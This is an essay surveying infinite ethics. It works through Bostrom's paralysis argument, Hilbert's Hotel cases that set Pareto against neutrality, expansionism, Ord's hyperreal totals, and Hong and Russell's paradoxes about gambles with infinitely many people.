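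Bostrom extends the argument to theories that give extra weight to the worst off, and to those that combine a duty to increase well-being with duties to keep promises, meet special obligations or refrain from killing. In these mixed theories the other duties still apply, but the duty to increase well-being gives no reason to choose one action over another. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) raise the same problem for longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future because so much value may lie there. If that value is infinite, no available action seems better than any other.

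Bostrom doesn't think an aggregative theory's virtues can make up for the implication that it makes no difference whether we cause another holocaust or prevent one. Every moral theory has some implications that are hard to accept, but he argues that this one is a failure "by everyone's standards", and that it affects every choice we actually face, not just far-fetched cases. A footnote mentions one philosopher, Quentin Smith, who seems to accept the conclusion. People can resist Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every earthly good, by saying that they don't want heaven infinitely much. Aggregative theorists can't give a similar reply, because they hold that a world is worth the sum of its parts, even when that sum is infinite. Bostrom concludes that they must solve the problem or give up their theory.

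### The drop and the bucket

The step most open to question is from "the total stays the same" to "the act makes no difference". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects it in *On infinite ethics*. He says that even as a total utilitarian he would not be too worried, because he could ask how much well-being an act adds instead of how much there is afterwards ("size of drop, not size of bucket"). In a world where infinitely many people are at well-being level 1, raising ten of them to level 2 adds 10.

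Bostrom considers a related proposal, that we should count only the effects of our own acts. He objects that an act could then be right or wrong without changing the total value of the world, which goes against the spirit of aggregative theories. That is true, but it seems a minor problem, because the reason to save a child is presumably not that doing so would increase the world's total value.

Carlsmith thinks the worse problems begin when the number of people added is also infinite. If a world contains infinitely many people with well-being of −1, and you add infinitely many more at −1, the old and new people can be numbered in a single list, like the guests in Hilbert's Hotel. That list is just like the original one. Many people accept a principle of neutrality (also called anonymity), on which two worlds are equally good if their people can be paired off at equal levels of well-being.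 The idea is that nobody's happiness counts for more just because of who they are. But here the principle implies that creating infinitely many suffering people makes the world no worse. Carlsmith imagines a button that does this once per second, and says nobody should lean on it casually, even if someone has pressed it before.

This problem differs from Bostrom's, in which a finite act doesn't change an infinite total but matters again if we count only the difference it makes. In Carlsmith's case, the difference is an infinite amount of suffering, so counting it gives a clear verdict, but that verdict conflicts with neutrality. It also depends on knowing which people are the extra ones. Suppose a third world has infinitely many people at −1, none of whom exists in the other two. Carlsmith wouldn't pay to swap the original world for this one, since each is an endless line of people at −1.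 He feels the same about swapping the enlarged world for the third. But if both are exactly as good as the third, they are exactly as good as each other, and the added suffering makes no difference to the world's value.

Carlsmith argues that future physics might let us affect infinitely many people, and that on some decision theories we already can. If the universe contains infinitely many people very like you who face the same choice, your giving to charity is evidence that they give too, and on these theories their gifts count as a reason for you to give. He also thinks ethics should guide infinite choices even if we never face one, so that a god deciding whether to create an infinite heaven or an infinite hell, for example, would have reason not to flip a coin.

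### Two nights at Hotel Hilbert

Bostrom has his own version of the hotel, which he calls Hotel Hilbert. Each guest has a well-being of either 1 or 0, and there are two ways the night could go:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good night | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Poor night | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

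Suppose the same guests would be in the same rooms either way. The guests in rooms 2, 5, 8 and so on are better off on the good night, and nobody is worse off. According to the Pareto principle, one world is better than another with the same people if it is better for some of them and worse for none, so the good night is better.

But the guests can also be paired off at equal levels. Take the happy guests in order of room number on each night and match the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, then do the same for the guests at 0:

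| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at 1, good night (room) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | … |
| Their partners, poor night (room) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | … |
| Guests at 0, good night (room) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | … |
| Their partners, poor night (room) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | … |

The pairing leaves nobody out on either night, so by neutrality the two nights are equally good. One night can't be both better than the other and equally good, so at least one of the principles is false. The conflict could not arise in a hotel with 300 rooms, because 200 guests would be happy on the good night and only 100 on the poor one, leaving 100 happy guests without a match.

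Bostrom uses the example against a form of expansionism that compares worlds region by region. In his version, the guests move. Starting from the poor night, the happy guest in room 4 goes to room 2, the one in room 7 to room 4, and the one in room 10 to room 5, while the guests with welfare 0 fill the gaps. Happy guests now occupy two rooms in three instead of one in three. If we judge by rooms, the manager has improved the world just by moving people around. Pareto applied to people doesn't imply this, since each guest is exactly as happy as before. Both versions end with the same row of numbers, which doesn't show whether the guest in room 2 became happier or a happy guest moved in. That difference matters under Pareto but not under neutrality.

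### Giving up Pareto

The logician Joel David Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara Montero take a neutral position. *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds* (2000) criticises an earlier principle for ranking infinite worlds and describes Hilbert's Hotel in a footnote. Its companion paper, *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000), makes a stronger claim. Hamkins and Montero still hold that extra goodness can't make a world worse, but in an example about money, they say that the extra makes you neither poorer nor richer.

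Hamkins and Montero's best-known example is a football team with infinitely many players, one at each level of talent …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. A trainer offers the coach to raise every player by 1. Afterwards there would still be exactly one player at each level, since the player who was at −2 would be at −1, the player who was at −1 would be at 0, and so on. Hamkins and Montero think the coach should not bother, because what matters is the pattern of talent, which would stay the same.

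The argument is easier to accept for football than for people. If the numbers are levels of well-being, it implies that relieving everyone's suffering by 1 unit, or by a million, would be just as pointless. Carlsmith points out that, by the same reasoning, lowering everyone's well-being by a million units would do no harm, because that doesn't change the pattern either.

### Keeping Pareto

The economist Luc Lauwers and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne defend Pareto in *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004). They begin by distinguishing two versions of the football example. If each player improves by 1 and then takes over the position of the player who used to be one level better, every position has the same talent as before, and they agree that the team is no better. But if the player at every position improves and stays put, they think the team is better. So before applying Pareto, we have to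 decide what to treat as the locations of value. Carlsmith shows why this matters with a case in which an endless series of people live in a room, one after another. If each of them lives for 1,000 years instead of 100, but is slightly less happy throughout, every life is better but every moment is worse. Carlsmith gives priority to people over moments, and Lauwers and Vallentyne also take people to be the natural locations in ethics.

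They then try to derive Pareto from principles that Hamkins and Montero mostly accept. Their steps are about football, but they work equally well for Bostrom's hotel:

1. Start with every guest at 0 and raise the guest in room 2 to 1. The totals are now finite, 0 before and 1 after, so the change is an improvement.
2. Raise the guests in rooms 5, 8, 11 and so on to 1 as well. Nobody loses, so the result is at least as good as after step 1, and therefore better than having everyone at 0.
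3. Give each guest, in both of these hotels, the well-being they have on the poor night. The hotel with everyone at 0 becomes the poor night (1, 0, 0, …). The improved hotel (0, 1, 0, …) becomes the good night (1, 1, 0, …). Since both received the same additions in the same places, the order should not change, so the good night is better.

Hamkins and Montero accept the principles behind the first two steps, so the disagreement is about the third. Lauwers and Vallentyne call its principle Zero Independence, and it implies that only the differences between two worlds matter for ranking them, not the levels they start from. They argue that this always holds for aggregative theories in finite worlds. But neutrality also always holds there, so we can't use finite cases to choose between the two principles, and Lauwers and Vallentyne grant that one can consistently deny Zero Independence.

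They also point out that in the football case a second pairing matches each trained player with someone who was less talented before training. They find it implausible that the two teams are equally good when such a pairing exists. This can't be the whole argument, because a third pairing matches each trained player with someone who was *more* talented before training. The difference must be that one of the pairings matches each player with himself. *Infinite utility* (2021) similarly holds that only a pairing that plausibly matches counterparts can support the claim that one infinite world is better than another, though it also doubts that Pareto over people always gives the right verdict. In the hotel, at least, the case for matching people with themselves is strong, because a guest who goes from 0 to 1 is better off even if someone else was already at 1.

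Pareto compares only worlds with the same people, so it doesn't settle what happens when the manager admits a new guest. For that case, Lauwers and Vallentyne consider a second world that contains everyone in the first at the same level, plus infinitely many more happy people. They argue that the second world has all the value of the first "plus much more", and that it is quite implausible to call the two equally good. They are relying on the rule that the whole is greater than the part. Cantor gave up this rule for counting, but his mathematics doesn't require us to give it up for value.

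Askell's thesis discusses at length a problem with keeping Pareto. If everyone gains 1 in the earlier world with well-being levels …, −1, 0, 1, …, the resulting second world is better by Pareto. A third world could have the same levels but entirely different people. It differs from each of the first two worlds only in who exists, so it should be equally good as each of them, if they can be compared at all. But it can't be equal to both, since the second is better than the first. Askell concludes that such worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other, and shows that Pareto and three other plausible principles together imply that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable.

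Carlsmith worries that incomparability could lose you money. Suppose you are about to create the first world, but you pay a dollar to create the second instead because it is better for everyone. Someone then offers you the third world in exchange for the second, and you may accept because the two are incomparable. If they then offer you the first world in exchange for the third, you may accept that too, which leaves you with the world you started with and a dollar less.

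A version of Pareto for gambles also runs into trouble. Hong and Russell (2024) give an example in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, set in a St. Petersburg branch of Hilbert's hotel. The manager can flip a coin until it lands heads and give every guest 2ⁿ units of happiness if that happens on the nth flip. Each guest's expected happiness is then ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which is infinite because every term equals 1. Alternatively, the manager can give the guest in each room n exactly 2ⁿ units without flipping the coin. That amount is always finite, so the gamble seems better for every guest. But suppose the first heads comes on the third flip. With the gamble, everyone gets 8 units. Without it, the guests in rooms 1 and 2 would have had less, the guest in room 3 the same, and infinitely many others at least 16. However the coin lands, only finitely many guests do better from the gamble,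 by a finite total amount, while infinitely many do worse. The option that looks better for everyone is therefore certain to turn out worse overall. Hong and Russell show that the conflict also arises on much weaker assumptions about risk and about how to add up different people's well-being, and they find all the consistent ways out "quite radical".

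## Can infinite worlds be compared so that one more person counts?

Suppose every guest in the full hotel has a well-being of 1, and the manager admits a newcomer who also has a well-being of 1 and would not otherwise have existed. The total well-being, as a cardinal number, is ℵ₀ both before and after. Some of the finer methods philosophers have proposed for comparing infinite worlds make the newcomer count, but the answer depends on whether we apply them to the guests or to the rooms.

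### Adding up the differences

We can ignore the totals and look only at what changes. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this rule Sum of Differences. For each location, take its value in world A and subtract its value in world B, then add up the results. World A is better if

Σ (V_A(l) − V_B(l)) > 0,

where V_A(l) is the value at location l in world A. If the sum is 0, the worlds are equally good. A location that is missing from a world counts as 0 there. The sum must also come out the same in whatever order we add the differences, or the rule gives no verdict.

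If the locations are people, each old guest has 1 before and after, so the difference is 0. The newcomer goes from absent to 1, so the differences sum to 1 and the new world is better. But if the locations are rooms, every room has someone at 1 before and after, so all the differences are 0 and the two worlds are equally good.

People seem the better choice, since the guests are happy and the rooms are not. Counting absence as 0 is more disputable, because it implies that creating a happy person improves the world, and some philosophers think only people who will exist anyway should count. They would say the same about a hotel with 200 rooms, so this disagreement has nothing to do with infinity.

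The rule's main limitation is that it often cannot rank two worlds. If the manager could replace all the guests with different people whose well-being is also 1, each old guest would contribute −1 and each new one +1, and the sum would depend on the order in which they were added. The same problem can arise when well-being is compared room by room. Suppose the rooms could have well-being of either 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Subtracting the second sequence from the first gives −1, 2, −1, 2, …, whose sum also depends on the order.

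### A growing region

Expansionism uses the positions of things in space and time to set the order in which their value is added up. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed an influential version in 1997. It compares the value in two worlds inside a region that grows outward from a starting point. One world is better if, from some size onward, the region contains more value in that world, whatever the starting point.

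In the example above, the first 100 rooms contain 250 units of well-being with 3, 2, 3, 2, … and 200 with the other sequence, and the gap keeps growing, so 3, 2, 3, 2, … is better. For the same reason, expansionism favours the good night at Bostrom's Hotel Hilbert.

Comparing worlds by the total well-being in each region gives a stranger answer about the newcomer, because it depends on where the guests sleep, even though the same people exist at the same level of well-being in both cases. If everyone moves up one room, each room still has one guest with a well-being of 1, so the world is no better. But if the newcomer sleeps on a sofa in the lobby and everyone else stays put, any region that includes the lobby contains 1 more unit of well-being than before, so the world is better.

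We can't fix this by growing a region of people instead, because people have no natural order like that of rooms, where you have to pass room 4 to get from room 3 to room 5. We could list people by age, height or surname, and each list would add them to the region in a different order.

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith describes a problem with this attention to position. Imagine an endless line of happy planets that will never have any contact with each other. If we pull them all an inch closer together, a large enough region will contain more of them. To use bigger numbers, suppose we move them from 100 light years apart to 99. Every stretch of 9,900 light years then has 100 planets instead of 99. If we also create a thousand terrible worlds, each as bad as a happy planet is good, the extra happy planets in a region outweigh them once it is more than 9.9 million light years long. A billion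 terrible worlds would just take a longer region. Expansionism therefore implies that the whole exchange is an improvement, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice any change.

In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson raises another difficulty, from physics. In one example, a civilisation on the planet Erid will last for ever, and a visiting spacecraft would set its planetary system moving very slightly. Everyone there would live the same life either way. But if we draw a growing circle in space and time around a fixed point, it takes longer to reach the lives on the moving planet, so expansionism implies that the visit makes things worse. The inhabitants of the moving planet could equally regard themselves as at rest, and expansionism would then imply that the visit makes things better. Physics gives no reason to prefer either view. Wilkinson proposes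 measuring distance in a way that all observers agree on, and using only regions that contain a finite amount of value within the part of the universe the agent can affect. The comparison then no longer depends on speed, but it still depends on position.

### Hyperreal totals

Expansionism can rank worlds, but it doesn't show how much better one world is than another, which we need to know when choosing between gambles. Hyperreal numbers could measure that difference. They extend the ordinary numbers with many different infinite values, and adding 1 to any of them gives a larger number.

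Bostrom (2011) proposed a way to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers, to compare infinite worlds. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) develops the same basic idea into a general theory of infinite sums. We write down a sum's running totals and treat the whole sequence as one number, instead of asking what the totals eventually reach. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and this number is called ω (omega). For 2 + 2 + 2 + …, they are 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω. If we raise one person's value in the first sum from 1 to 3, every running total from that point on is 2 higher, so the new total is ω + 2.

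This table shows what happens when the newcomer arrives:

| What we add up | Running totals | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms 1, 2, 3, … before the newcomer arrives | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| The same rooms once everyone has moved up and room 1 is empty | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| The same rooms with the newcomer in room 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| The old guest list, with the newcomer added as number 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5, … | ω + 1 |

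When we count by room, the newcomer adds 1, but this only makes up for the 1 lost when everyone moved. When we count by the old guest list, nobody moves, so the total rises to ω + 1. The third and fourth rows have the same people in the same order, with the newcomer first, and differ only in how those people are numbered.

Ord also uses these totals to calculate numerosity, the measure of size on which a part is always smaller than the whole. Counting 1 for each member gives ω for the positive whole numbers and 2ω + 1 for all whole numbers, including zero and the negatives. There are about √ω square numbers, which is infinite but an infinitely small fraction of ω. But these sizes depend on how we number things. If the newcomer is number 0, there are ω + 1 guests in ω rooms, even though each room has exactly one guest.

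In the second row of the table, the total falls by 1 when everyone changes rooms, even though all the guests are as happy as before. This seems to conflict with Ord's summary of *Evaluating the infinite*, which says that rearrangements like those in Hilbert's Hotel no longer produce counterintuitive effects on this theory. Ord acknowledges a similar effect in the paper and argues that we can't avoid it if we accept Pareto. If the values 1, 2, 3, … all move along one place, the result is 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Leaving everyone in place and taking 1 from each gives the same row, and that is worse by Pareto. A rule that depends only on the row of numbers must therefore count the move as worse too.

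### Choosing an ultrafilter

We compare two hyperreal numbers by comparing their sequences step by step. If one sequence is larger from some step onwards, its number is larger. But sometimes each sequence is ahead infinitely often. Bostrom gives the example of a world with values 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …. An empty world's total is always 0, so this rule doesn't settle which of the two worlds is better.

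The answer depends on something called an ultrafilter, which decides in advance which steps count. For every set of steps, it calls either that set or the set of all the other steps "large", and two numbers are equal if they agree on a large set. A set that leaves out only finitely many steps is always large. The choices must also be consistent, so the overlap of two large sets has to be large too. In Bostrom's example, exactly one of these three sets is large:

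- steps 1, 4, 7, …, where the total is 1
- steps 2, 5, 8, …, where it is −1
- steps 3, 6, 9, …, where it is 0

So the world is better than nothing, worse than nothing or exactly as good, depending on which ultrafilter we use. Nothing about the world makes one ultrafilter the correct choice. Nobody can fully describe one either, because proving that they exist requires the axiom of choice, which doesn't provide a way to construct them.

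Ord's solution is to accept a claim as definitely true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. This leaves open whether Bostrom's world is better than nothing, but adding 7 to one of its values definitely raises the total by 7. The resulting ranking matches that of an older rule used by economists, which ranks one sequence above another if its running total eventually stays ahead. Ord points out that the hyperreal numbers are useful mainly for measuring how much better one sequence is than another.

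Ordinary numbers would be easier to use, but they can't always measure the value of an infinite sequence while satisfying anonymity and a weakened form of Pareto. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show that this is possible only if the levels of well-being don't include a series that continues endlessly in both directions, like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. The measure they construct also stays the same however we rearrange the values, so it can't always register one person's gain. If infinitely many guests are at 1 and infinitely many at 0, raising one guest from 0 to 1 gives the same result as rearranging the original row.

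*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) proves that no rule satisfying Pareto can rank every pair of worlds without relying on how people are numbered. We can see why by imagining a hotel with infinitely many guests in red, infinitely many in blue, and one guest, Ada, in green. The reds are happy on Monday, the blues on Tuesday, and the reds and Ada on Wednesday. Everyone else is at 0.

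If we pair the reds with the blues and swap each pair, Monday's pattern becomes Tuesday's and vice versa. A rule that ignores who is who can't rank either one higher, so if it has to rank them, it must rank them equally. The same is true of Tuesday and Wednesday, because we can also pair the reds and Ada with the blues. Monday and Wednesday must then be equally good. But Wednesday is better by Pareto, since Ada is happier and nobody is worse off. If Ada is to count, we must leave some worlds unranked or let the ranking depend on how we label people.

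### From rooms to real worlds

Ord says he can't see how to apply his method to an infinite set of people, so the ω + 1 in the table is not his verdict on real populations. He instead considers well-being spread through space and adds it up inside a growing cube or sphere. If every unit of volume contains the same amount ρ, the total is ρω³, after adjusting for the shape of the region. Adding 5 units of well-being somewhere raises the total by 5.

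But the sphere needs a centre, and space has no natural one. In one of Bostrom's examples, the locations on an endless line have values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If we start at −1 and add the next value on each side at every step, the running totals are −1, −3, −5, …, which gives −2ω + 1. Starting at 1 gives 2ω − 1. Moving the centre by two places changes the world's calculated value from infinitely negative to infinitely positive. Bostrom suggests starting from the person making the decision, but then people in different places could disagree about which world is better. Ord accepts that the theory needs much more work before it could apply to a physically realistic universe.

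In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied, who had been worried about the problem, finds Ord's approach convincing. The approach answers the complaint that adding 1 to an infinite total never changes anything, but it doesn't provide a starting point or a numbering for people who have neither.

### Reasoning about the part we can affect

We may not need to settle any of this for most practical choices. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that nearly every proposal for extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds agrees with Sum of Differences, at least for its preferred kind of location. So when two worlds differ at only finitely many locations, we can compare them as if only those locations existed. If you save a drowning child, the infinitely many unaffected people each add 0 to the sum, and you can ignore them.

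They extend the rule to uncertain choices by comparing probabilities. For each person and each level of well-being, they multiply that level by the change in the probability that the person has it, then add up the results. This lets us ignore some people we might affect. Long after the stars have burned out, for example, random fluctuations might occasionally produce conscious brains. Our choices today could influence which brains appear, but we can't predict how, so the probabilities are the same whatever we do.

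The harder cases are those in which we can predictably affect infinitely many people. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this is unlikely but not impossible, since our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations. Some of these cases are still easy. If everyone in an infinite future population would have a good life, raising the probability that it exists from 50% to 51% is an improvement. They leave three others unsolved:

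- The population would include infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, and you can make it more likely to exist.
- Its probability stays the same, but your choice determines which people it contains.
- You can influence its values or institutions, so that well-being is more likely to be 2, 6, 2, 6, … and less likely to be 3, 4, 3, 4, ….

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that such options may be incomparable. This matters most for choices that affect the long-term future, because those choices could make an infinite population more or less likely. For ordinary choices, their argument seems to solve infinitarian paralysis, provided we compare the same people across worlds. If we compared rooms instead, the newcomer would still make no difference.

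### When everyone's chances are the same

Risk creates a problem that better ways of totalling infinite value can't solve. In Hong and Russell's St. Petersburg hotel, a gamble seems better for every guest but is certain to turn out worse overall. This example requires unlimited happiness and infinitely many winners, but another of theirs, Two Teams, requires neither.

The guests are split into a red team and a blue team. Each team has groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2 to the power n² people in the nth group. Hilbert can hand out cakes in two ways. In "One Team Wins", he flips a coin to choose a team, then flips it again until it lands heads. If this takes n more flips, everyone in the nth group of the chosen team gets a cake. In "Both Teams Can Win", he just flips the coin until it lands heads. If the first flip is heads, nobody gets a cake. Otherwise, if the first heads is on flip n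 + 1, everyone in the nth group of both teams gets one.

Every guest has the same chance of a cake either way. Someone in the first group, for example, has a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼ in One Team Wins, and a chance of ¼ in Both Teams Can Win, since the first heads must come on the second flip. But the number of cakes is different:

| First heads | Cakes in One Team Wins | Cakes in Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
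| Flip 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flip 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Flip 3 | 512 | 32 |
| Flip 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

One Team Wins gives out more cakes however the coin lands, so it is better if we judge by results. If we judge by each person's prospects, though, the two options are equally good. Only finitely many people ever get a cake, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing infinite amounts of well-being.

Hyperreal totals don't resolve this. If we add up the expected cakes by coin flip, the first two flips contribute 5 in One Team Wins (½ × 2 + ¼ × 16) and 1 in Both Teams Can Win (¼ × 4), and the gap keeps growing. If we add them up by group, the first two groups contribute 5 in each, and the totals stay equal. Both methods eventually count everything, so the answer again depends on the order.

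Hong and Russell prove that the following four principles can't all be true:

- **Ex ante Pareto:** if an option's prospects are at least as good for each person, it is at least as good overall.
- **Statewise dominance:** if an option is certain to turn out better, it is better.
- **Interpersonal compensation:** large enough benefits to finitely many people can make up for any loss to finitely many others.
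- **Stochastic compensation:** if someone loses a benefit in one event, a large enough benefit in another event that is at least as likely can make up for it.

They dismiss giving up statewise dominance, because the point of ranking gambles is to get better results. Ord is more willing to give up a related principle, that a gamble can't be worth more than every possible outcome. The hyperreal theory violates this principle by giving the standard St. Petersburg gamble an infinite value, although every prize is finite. Someone who gave up a guaranteed infinite good for a ticket to this gamble would be certain to regret it. Ord's best guess is that the principle fails in infinite cases.

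We could reject stochastic compensation by ignoring very long runs of tails. Hong and Russell object that we would then sometimes have to prefer a chance of one cake to twice that chance of a hundred cakes, just because the hundred cakes depend on a longer run.

Giving up interpersonal compensation would mean either that some people count for less than others or that gains to some people can hardly ever make up for losses to others. The simplest theory of the second kind implies that saving a drowning child doesn't make the world better if you muddy your shoes doing it.

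Finally, we could give up ex ante Pareto. Someone might do this because, like Hamkins and Montero, they care about the overall pattern rather than who has what. Others might keep Pareto for outcomes but deny that each person's risks matter in themselves. On that view, an option that gives everyone a larger risk of some harm can be better than one that gives everyone a smaller risk of it.
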